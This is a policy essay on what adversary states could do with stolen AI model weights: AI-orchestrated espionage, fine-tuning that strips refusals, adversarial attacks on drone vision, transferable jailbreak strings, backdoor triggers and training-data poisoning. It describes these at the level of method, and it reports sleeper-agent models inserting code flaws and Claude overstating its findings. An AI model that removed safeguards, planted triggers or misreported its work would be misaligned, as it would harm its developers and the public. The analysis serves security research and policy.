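When a spy agency rents a model, its requests pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can notice a suspicious pattern, close the accounts, warn the victims and pass its records to investigators. Anthropic did all of this in September 2025, when it detected a hacking campaign by a group it linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company spent ten days determining the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them.

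An agency that runs the model on its own machines faces none of this. Nobody else sees its requests, and the developer cannot keep logs, close an account, or cut off access in a crisis. The agency's targets and plans also stay secret. Hackers who use Claude show an American company which networks interest them, and an army that used a rented American model to plan an attack on American forces would be sending its plans to an American company.

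Without logs, victims of an AI attack may never learn which model was used. In July 2026, a team of up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the agents mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream analyzed the attack but could not tell which model the agents ran on. A commercial developer could search its logs for such an attack, but if the attackers ran the model themselves, only they have the logs.

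Attackers can also hide behind someone else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group who used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stolen key hides the user's identity, but the requests still go to the developer, which can revoke the key.

An adversary that steals a model still needs chips and engineers to run it and gets no upgrades. Privacy is a poor reason to steal one, because anyone can run an open-weight model just as privately.

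### How long safeguards last

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and this safeguard is stored in the weights. They also run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and have staff who investigate suspicious accounts. A thief who copies only the weights has to deal only with the trained refusals.

A model's trained refusals have proved easy to remove. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining Meta's largest chat model of the time on a single graphics processor. Afterward it refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two standard tests and did about as well as before on tests of general ability. A current frontier model is much larger and would cost more to retrain, but the cost would have to rise many thousandfold to deter a state. A thief inside a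 developer's network might not need to retrain anything, since developers keep versions without refusal training for their own tests.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined two such defenses in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and found that small changes to the test conditions could defeat them. A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out texts relevant to biological weapons. Their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the excluded material, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

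That method suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out papers on a few pathogens and still sell a useful model, but a model without knowledge of software flaws can't help programmers fix them. Developers therefore want their models to have most of the knowledge a hacker needs, and they rely on refusals and monitoring to control its use. A state that held the weights could remove the refusals and avoid the monitoring.

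### The nearest real cases

No publicly known case involves stolen frontier model weights. In the closest cases, users rented or downloaded an American model, or used a Chinese one whose developer had allegedly distilled American models.

| Case | How the users obtained the model | Use against the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Rented, through accounts with Anthropic | Yes, if any of the targets were American |
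| Russian espionage disclosed in September 2026 | Rented, through Anthropic's service | In part |
| ChatBIT, a PLA research project | Downloaded from Meta, then used against Meta's terms | None shown |
| PLA tools built on DeepSeek | Chinese open-weight models, allegedly distilled in part from American ones | None shown |

### Espionage through Claude accounts

The group Anthropic caught in September 2025 had built a system around the programming tool Claude Code. The system split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and separate copies of Claude carried them out. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defenses.

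Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The other tools were mostly standard security programs that anyone can download.

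The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. Claude's output often overstated its findings, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that some researchers doubt whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Outsiders have little way to check, because Anthropic published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that investigators usually share, and did not explain how it knew that the Chinese state was behind the group. The 80 to 90 percent figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures how much of the work the AI did,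 not how much of the operation succeeded. But Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a report that hackers got its product to break into government agencies.

The Congressional Research Service also writes that the group targeted the code behind Claude, but Anthropic describes a group that used Claude as a tool against other organizations. The mistake matters because attacking Claude's code would be attempted theft, whereas this group used a capability it had rented.

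Anthropic says only that the campaign's targets were in several countries, and its report doesn't name any of them. People still often cite the campaign as proof that China has used American AI against the United States. Any attacks on American agencies or companies would be exploitation, but attacks on other targets may have been self-use.

The Russian case has a clearer American connection. Anthropic linked the group behind it to Midnight Blizzard, the hackers whom Western governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and targeted people connected to US foreign policy. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The group also stole the development software for a drone's vision system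 and spent several days working out how the system was built.

The operations against people connected to US foreign policy were exploitation, while those against Ukraine were self-use by the definition used here, although they may have done more damage.

In both cases the attackers used models that Anthropic sold to the public, and Anthropic eventually stopped them. Anthropic found no malicious hacking through its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards against it. But a developer can only report misuse of its own service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The known cases therefore involve rented models partly because their misuse is the easiest to detect.

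### Llama in Chinese military research

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, report that the team further trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The team intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, and hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command.

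The researchers wrote that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they measured this or whether the model had entered service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the project had achieved. Meta had a reason to play down the project, but her point about the small amount of data is fair.

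Meta released Llama's weights publicly, so nobody stole them, but its terms prohibited military use and espionage. Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized, but it had few ways to enforce its terms. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, makes the same point about the terms of the later Llama 3. Anthropic, by contrast, could close the accounts of the hackers who broke its terms.

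Pomfret and Pang found two other papers, one in which researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer used Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic jamming, and one that described police using Llama to process large amounts of data. The police work is self-use. On the public evidence, so are ChatBIT and the jamming research, because neither was part of an operation against American forces. The jamming research is the closest of the three to exploitation, since an air force that trains to jam an advanced opponent's radar probably has the United States in mind.

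### The claims about DeepSeek and China's military

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, the official said this support went beyond letting the army use DeepSeek's open models. The official also said that DeepSeek gave user data to China's surveillance apparatus and appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and related organizations. Reuters could not verify the records. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese ministries that Reuters contacted responded to the main claim.

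Researchers have since found better evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, counted dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 in which the PLA sought tools based on the models. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that mentioned DeepSeek's models but could not verify all of the foundation's findings.

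McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes notices they collected at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber training range that worked with DeepSeek and other large models and offered "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration." Other notices sought DeepSeek models to command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda and "psychological attack." One from August 2025 requested translation, document writing and flight path analysis.

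A tender is only a request, so it doesn't show that anyone delivered the system, that it worked or that anyone used it in an operation. McFaul and Bresnick accept that the documents don't support broad claims about what the PLA has adopted. The numbers are also small next to the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement site posts every day, by the Jamestown Foundation's count. The foundation also found that some Chinese military researchers had complained that a DeepSeek model proposed overly aggressive target assignments and that tests of the models had been too small to trust.

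The tenders are weaker evidence against DeepSeek itself. Its weights are free to download, and other companies, most of them private, won the contracts that the Jamestown Foundation examined. The PLA could buy all those tools without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, just as it used Llama without Meta's. The official's claim that DeepSeek did more than publish its models is the important one, but little public evidence supports it.

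US government action since then doesn't settle the question. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek in 2025 for the Entity List, which bars unlicensed American exports to the companies on it. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had not published the listing, because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The committee's approval suggests that several departments found the case persuasive, but they may have seen evidence that nobody else can assess.

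In July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the reasons concern DeepSeek's servers in China and the Chinese authorities' possible access to American data. This is a danger to DeepSeek's users in the United States, but it is not evidence of military work in China. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security, a phrase the ministry had also used about the Entity List in June, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

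Even wide use of DeepSeek by the PLA would count as exploitation of US-developed AI only if the models' useful abilities came from American models and the PLA directed those abilities at the United States. The first condition is hard to establish. When the unit in Anhui published its notice in March 2025, DeepSeek's leading models were V3 and R1. The White House's AI czar had already accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, but the public evidence doesn't show how much V3 and R1 gained from that. A tender that mentions DeepSeek therefore doesn't show that the PLA is using something taken from OpenAI or Anthropic.

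### How far ahead American models are

The best public measure of American AI models' hacking ability comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), covers a model that Anthropic announced in April and offered only to selected organizations. Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

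No defenders were watching the simulated network, so a well-guarded one would be harder to attack. But American developers have built stronger models since April.

Open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article from 2025, cites estimates that Chinese AI trailed American AI by seven to ten months. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put that open-weight model, released in April, about eight months behind the American frontier across several fields, including cybersecurity.

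Moonshot's K3, released in July, may have narrowed the gap. Moonshot reported that K3 nearly matched Claude Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, and much hacking is ordinary command-line work. But the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software or take over a network. K3 could match the American models on routine work and still be well behind on the hardest attacks.

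A thief could also gain more than the gap between published models. The Cipher Brief's article argues that the real danger is the loss of unreleased models. If the best open model were eight months behind the best model on sale, and the best unreleased model three months ahead of it, stealing the unreleased model would put a thief eleven months ahead of the open one.

### From "could" to "would"

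People who argue for guarding American models often infer what an adversary would do with one from what it could do. The Cipher Brief, for instance, argues that because China's military already uses American open models, it would probably use stolen ones too. That is likely, but it doesn't show what the military would use them for.

An adversary that could use this capability for espionage would probably do so. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a scanning system and a relay run by a Chinese contractor group. According to Lee, the group worked for a company whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the PLA. NASA and the US Senate were on its target list. The group had been active since 2018 and broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in 2024. Human engineers had built its scanning system, and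 a group with this record would almost certainly use a better tool if it had one.

Sabotage such as shutting down an American power grid could start a war. A stolen model would make such an attack easier, but it wouldn't give China a reason to order one. US agencies said in 2024 that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had gained access to American infrastructure so that it could disrupt that infrastructure in a conflict. The likelihood of such an attack, or of an army using a stolen model against American forces, depends mostly on whether there is a war.

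The inference is weakest when the thief is a company. Linwei Ding wanted to build a business with Google's files, and the Chinese developers accused of distillation sell their models to customers. The technology may not stay in commercial use, because the state can buy it or demand it, but someone in the government would still have to want that model for an operation against the United States.

### Whether adversaries need American models

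If adversaries already have models good enough for their purposes, stealing an American one would change little. Some evidence suggests they do. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for part of the work. The firm's chief analyst called DeepSeek "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails." The contractor group broke into American agencies with a scanning system that didn't need AI agents.

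The objection is right that a theft should count only for the harm it adds. Suppose a spy agency attacks 30 American organizations a month. It breaks into four with its own model and would break into seven with a stolen one, so the theft is responsible for three of the seven. If the agency's own model catches up after eight months, the theft has caused 24 of the 56 break-ins over that period.

But "good enough" depends on the target. In a long attack, small differences in reliability add up. If a model completes each step with probability s, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 steps of an attack like the British institute's is:

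P = s³²

A model with a 96 percent chance of success at each step would finish 27 percent of its attempts, close to Mythos Preview's 3 in 10. With a 90 percent chance, it would finish only 3.4 percent. In a real attack, a model can often recover from a mistake, but a modest lead in skill can still make a large difference to the result.

An attacker with the weaker model can make up for this by trying more often. Ten independent attempts at 3.4 percent give just under a 30 percent chance of at least one success, slightly better than one attempt with the stronger model. But each failure may alert the defenders and lead them to close the gap the attacker was using. A stolen frontier model would therefore add little against a poorly defended company, which a patient intruder can attack repeatedly, and most against a well-guarded military or intelligence network, where the attacker might not get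 a second attempt.

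## Using a copy to defeat or corrupt the original

A state that holds a copy of an American model can also study the copy to find inputs that make the original fail, or to work out how to alter the original so that it misbehaves.

### Inputs that make a model err

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A photograph of a truck may look unchanged to a person while the model labels it a tree. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error, but an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase it:

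maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is the correct label, f is the model and L is the loss, which measures the model's error. The alteration is δ, and ε limits its size so that the picture still looks normal.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave a simple explanation of why tiny alterations can work. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by 2 (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01). If a total of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent probability that the image shows a truck, reducing the total to −1 cuts that probability to 27 percent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02.

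A pattern on a real object also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore maximizes the average error over many simulated viewing conditions t:

maximize E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)] over δ

In a physical attack, the pattern doesn't have to be invisible, but it has to fit on the object. The best-known example is the altered stop sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), by Kevin Eykholt and colleagues. They put black and white stickers on a real sign, and their classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, and it only had to label cropped pictures of signs. A self-driving car also has to find the sign in the scene, and it may have a map that shows where to stop.

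### Why possession makes the search easier

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. One forward pass and one backward pass through the model are enough to calculate it for every pixel. Security researchers describe an attacker who has the weights as having white-box access.

An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate the gradient from the answers. The crudest way is to change one number in the input at a time. A color image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, so a single estimate would take 921,601 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Better methods need far fewer. The MIT team that got Google's image service to label a picture of rifles "helicopter" counted the queries its attacks needed in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*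 (Ilyas and colleagues, 2018). On a standard image classifier, the median attack took about 11,550 queries when the model returned a probability for every label, and about 2.7 million when it returned only a label.

Google's service answered anyone who sent it a picture, but an enemy can't send thousands of test pictures to an American drone in flight. Having a copy of the model therefore matters more for attacking military systems than commercial ones. A copy also lets the attacker search in private for inputs that fool the model, whereas a developer can notice millions of strange queries to its service.

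Partial knowledge of a model also helps attackers. *Researchers demonstrate new technique for stealing AI models* (Shipman, 2024) describes how a team at North Carolina State University recovered a model's design from a Google chip made for running AI in devices. The team placed a probe on the chip and recorded its electromagnetic signals while the model ran. They then compared the signals from the first layer with 5,000 recordings of known layers, picked the best match, and used it to choose the candidates for the next layer.

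Working layer by layer makes the search manageable. A model with 50 layers and 5,000 candidates for each takes 250,000 comparisons, whereas trying every combination would take 5,000⁵⁰. The method recovered the architecture and layer settings with a reported accuracy of 99.91 percent, but it did not recover the learned weights, so a thief would still need to train a substitute. It also requires access to the running device and a second device of the same kind, which an army could get by capturing two drones.

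### Transfer to related models

An adversarial example developed on one model sometimes works against another. Models trained for the same task on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so they share some weaknesses. An attacker can therefore practice on a substitute, though the resulting attacks are less likely to work against the original than attacks developed on an exact copy.

Attacks developed on one language model can also work on others. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the gradients of open-weight models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose weights they didn't have. At least one string worked for 87 percent of the requests on GPT-3.5, 47 percent on GPT-4 and 2 percent on Claude 2.

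Vicuna, one of the open models, had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5. If so, distillation gives an attacker a better practice target as well as a cheaper product. Stolen weights would be better still, because the attacker could search for such strings on the original model directly. The attacker's aim here is to get past the safeguards on the developer's own service, rather than to remove them from a stolen copy. The developer's screening programs are separate from the main model, so an attacker who has only that model's weights has white-box access to only part of the system.

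### A captured drone's vision model

Suppose an American drone that recognizes vehicles crashes behind enemy lines. Unless encryption or tamper protection prevents it, the enemy's engineers copy the drone's vision model onto their own computers. They run footage of their trucks through the copy to confirm that it recognizes them. Then they use software to search for markings that lower the model's confidence on average across different heights, angles and weather. They paint the best pattern on a truck, film it from the air, and run the film through the copy. They can repeat this for weeks without the Americans finding out.

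The markings should also work on other drones of the same version as the crashed one, because a manufacturer normally loads the same weights into all of them. Suppose the model misses a marked truck 60 percent of the time. Three drones with unrelated models that err independently would all miss it only 22 percent of the time (0.6³). Three drones with identical models, looking from about the same angle, would tend to make the same mistake, so all three could miss it close to 60 percent of the time. Sending more identical drones would therefore help much less than a commander might expect.

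The markings could still fail. A heat-sensing camera might detect the engine regardless of the paint, and a human operator might notice a strangely striped truck. If the drones' model were updated, the engineers would need to capture another drone or hope that the existing markings still worked.

### The FlyTrap experiments

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested both white-box and transfer attacks on drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and moves to keep the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as though the person had walked away. The researchers, at the University of California, Irvine, printed patterns on umbrellas to make the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box becomes half as tall, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the size.

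They optimized patterns against four tracking models, using videos of two people in two places, and tested the patterns on separate videos of the same people and places. A "progressive" pattern kept shrinking the box as the drone came closer. The results below are averages over strict and lenient definitions of success.

| Pattern on the umbrella | Success on the model it was made for | Success on the other models |
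|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 53.6% | 4.0% |
| Simpler version | 33.9% | 13.1% |

The progressive pattern was about 13 times as successful on the known model as on the others, which is good evidence that an exact copy is valuable. The simpler version transferred better, probably because one of its patterns looked like a standing person, which any person-tracking model is trained to detect. On the known model, however, the simpler version did slightly worse than a plain photograph of the person being followed, which scored 36.0 percent.

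In the physical white-box tests, an operator carried a drone by hand toward the umbrella until the box regained its original size. Both progressive patterns brought the drone within half a meter every time. Xie and colleagues also report a 100 percent success rate at bringing drones within the nine-meter range of a net gun, but this result is less impressive because the trials started between 6 and 12 meters away.

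The real flights used three consumer drones whose models the researchers had not seen, with 10 flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 meters away and came within nine meters in 60 percent of flights, but it never crashed. The much lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow people from about two meters, crashed in 60 and 80 percent of flights, respectively. Only the umbrella with the human-like shape worked on all three drones.

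These flights are therefore evidence that attacks transfer to real products, while the evidence for white-box access comes from video and the hand-carried drone. None of this evidence involved a military system. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, a March 2026 article on Military.com, quotes DJI as saying it makes drones only for "peaceful, civilian use." US police departments already use drones that track people, so the weakness also matters outside war.

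### Russia and the Hornet drone

A case similar to the captured-drone example involves the Hornet, an American-made attack drone flown by Ukrainian forces. On December 6, 2026, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that his center had opened a Hornet's "brain." According to *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti, the engineers ran the drone's software in a flight simulator. They had it find and attack simulated targets until they understood how it worked. Kuzyakin said they also gained access to protocols and data libraries used by the Ukrainian army.

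Kuzyakin's center develops drones and has an interest in looking capable. The report includes no outside confirmation, and it doesn't say that the engineers found a weakness or that Russian forces have used one. In October, Kuzyakin had dismissed the idea that the Hornet contained "smart AI," saying it used preset algorithms to navigate and recognize objects, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). Both statements can be true, since a fixed recognition model can still be worth studying, but the October one makes the "brain" sound less remarkable.

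Lenta.ru's *В России высказались о копировании технологий США* (2026) reports that the Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov said the hack would let Russia copy American technology. Using the copied technology in Russian drones against Ukraine would be self-use, while using it to make other Hornets miss their targets would be exploitation, even though Ukraine would suffer most directly.

Russian troops had tried to fool the Hornet months earlier. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's June 2026 article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, describes military vehicles painted with bold stripes like those on First World War ships. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chapple that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution," meaning that they no longer look like the pictures the model was trained on. He thought the tactic might work better than many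 people realize, but that any particular paint job would not work for long.

Painting stripes on a truck takes much less knowledge than designing an optimized pattern. Anyone can guess that a recognition model has seen few striped trucks, and no public evidence suggests that the Russians chose the stripes by testing them on a captured model. Novak (2026), in *Ovako odsad izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, reports that many people doubt the stripes work, because human operators still take part in the key decisions. A pattern that hides a truck from the software may make it easier for a person to see. If Kuzyakin's engineers have a working copy of the model, they could test how well the stripes fool it and look for something better.

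### SABER and the lack of battlefield evidence

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created a program called SABER to test how well such attacks work on military equipment. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), presented to possible contractors in March 2025, stated that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings." DARPA's *SABER* page says that researchers have manipulated AI through its inputs since at least 2014, but usually in simulations or under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. It concludes that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown.

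The lack of evidence DARPA described doesn't mean that military systems can resist the attacks, and DARPA might leave classified work out of a public statement. FlyTrap has since brought down consumer drones in real flights, but researchers set the conditions, and nobody at the controls was trying to save the drone. The striped trucks were an attempt under battlefield conditions, but no published measurement shows how often a Hornet missed one.

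The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, found that existing research considered attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model. It found these unlikely to be practical against deployed systems with their usual protections, except for attacks that transfer from more accessible models. This is a good reason to doubt that such attacks would be practical for an enemy who has only seen a drone from a distance. It is a much weaker reason if the enemy has captured the drone or stolen its software, because that enemy already has the access the attacks require.

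SABER could measure how much this access matters. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the program will give its attackers different amounts of information about the systems and compare the results. The attackers must also consider several sensors at once, because paint that fools one camera may have no effect on the other sensors. The ground vehicle has color cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and the drone has color and heat-sensing cameras.

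The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the attackers try to reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, they try to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance and strike missions. Bastian proposed scoring the attackers with this formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled to a common range, and the θ weights add up to one. A higher R means a more effective team, but R alone doesn't show how much harm the attacks do, because it also rises when they take less time and money to produce. For example, if the weights are equal and P, T and C all start at 0.9, R is 1.11. If the team then cuts T and C to 0.6 without slowing the vehicle any further, R rises to 1.43. That 29 percent improvement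 is well above the program's 20 percent target for the third experiment.

As of early December 2026, the public record contains contract awards but no exercise results. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May that includes field tests. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a four-month planning stage before the first exercise. If the schedule began with the February award, that exercise would end in early 2027, so the lack of results doesn't suggest that the attacks failed.

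### Changing the model itself

An attacker who corrupts a model changes its behavior by altering its weights or tampering with its training data, whereas an adversarial example leaves the model unchanged. The National Academies use "AI corruption" more broadly, to include accidents and attacks that make a system reveal hidden information.

An intruder who can copy a weights file may, with the right permissions, also be able to alter it. For the attack to work, the developer must then deploy the altered version. A stolen copy lets the thief make the change on their own computers and check that the model still passes ordinary tests. The thief then needs only a brief opportunity to replace the original.

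The most worrying change is a hidden trigger, or backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular input appears, then does what the attacker wants. A drone's vision model might recognize every tank except those with a certain symbol on the turret. A programming model might write safe code for most customers and flawed code for one government agency.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to find a well-chosen backdoor trigger. A trigger made of three words in order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could be any of 125 trillion sequences. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about four years, and a fourth word would raise that to roughly 200,000 years. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find from queries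 alone.

### Experiments with hidden triggers

In *BadEdit*, Yanzhou Li and colleagues (2024) planted triggers in language models by directly editing a small share of the weights. The attack needed only 15 examples and worked up to 100 percent of the time. An intruder with write access might attempt something similar, but the models tested were already old and had at most about 6 billion parameters. The experiment also began with full control of the weights, and getting that control is the hard part for a real attacker.

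A trigger may survive the developer's later training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Training against examples of the bad behavior sometimes taught a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. Anthropic's researchers later found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could detect nearly all such cases. A developer has the access needed to run this test, but the researchers tried it only on backdoors that Anthropic had built.

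Attackers can also poison training data without entering the developer's network. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents designed to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data.

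This undermines the assumption that a bigger training set dilutes the poison. But gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice. The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model sabotage code for one customer, or that such a trigger would survive all of a developer's filtering and later training.

The closest public case involving a state is Pravda, a pro-Russian network that has published millions of articles that seem meant more for chatbots than for people. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August found a rate of only 5 percent, which it attributed mostly to a lack of better sources on the topics. Chatbots also search the web while answering, so a false answer doesn't prove that anyone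 corrupted the model. The case involves no hidden trigger, and publishing propaganda online doesn't require a stolen copy.

A copy matters more when the attacker can influence the training data of a particular military system. Bastian lists several places where an attacker could do this, including the scene in front of the sensors, the database of collected images and the model itself. An army could stage misleading scenes for American drones to film, and use a captured model to predict what a later version would learn from the footage.

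The defenders' natural response to striped trucks is to retrain the drones' model on new pictures of them as quickly as possible, but the enemy chose what those pictures show. Checking the pictures more carefully makes poisoning harder, but it also gives the enemy more time to exploit the old model's weaknesses. The National Academies call this an inherent trade-off of retraining with data from the field.

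## Is exploitation worse than self-use?

The argument that exploitation is worse has three premises. Self-use deprives the developer or its country of an advantage, while exploitation damages something they already have. Exploitation can also turn their reliance on a technology into a weakness, because the more they depend on a system, the more an enemy gains by defeating it. And the damage may stay hidden until a crisis, when there is no time to repair it.

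The record of AI theft is too short to test these premises. Older cases, such as those involving a wartime bomber and the NSA's hacking tools, offer better evidence, although none closely resembles the theft of a frontier model.

### Lost advantages and direct damage

In 1944 four American B-29s, then the most advanced bombers, came down in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and later let them escape through Iran, but it kept the planes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them. Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart and measured, weighed and photographed thousands of pieces. They kept a second as a reference and used a third for test flights. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and by 1950 Soviet long-range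 regiments had more than 270. Estimates of the total built range from 850, in CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*, to about 1,000, in Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*.

The Tu-4 fought in no decisive battles, but it ended the American monopoly on such a bomber and threatened the United States itself. If the Soviets had first seized Iceland and Greenland, it could have reached most US industrial areas on one-way flights. The United States and Canada responded with chains of radar stations and interceptor bases. According to Ingenium, which runs Canada's national science museums, they also expected jet bombers to replace the Tu-4, so the copied bomber was only part of the reason for the spending. Building the bombers was self-use, and only planning or flying a particular strike on the United States would have been exploitation. The self-use was still expensive for the Americans because they had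 to prepare for the exploitation.

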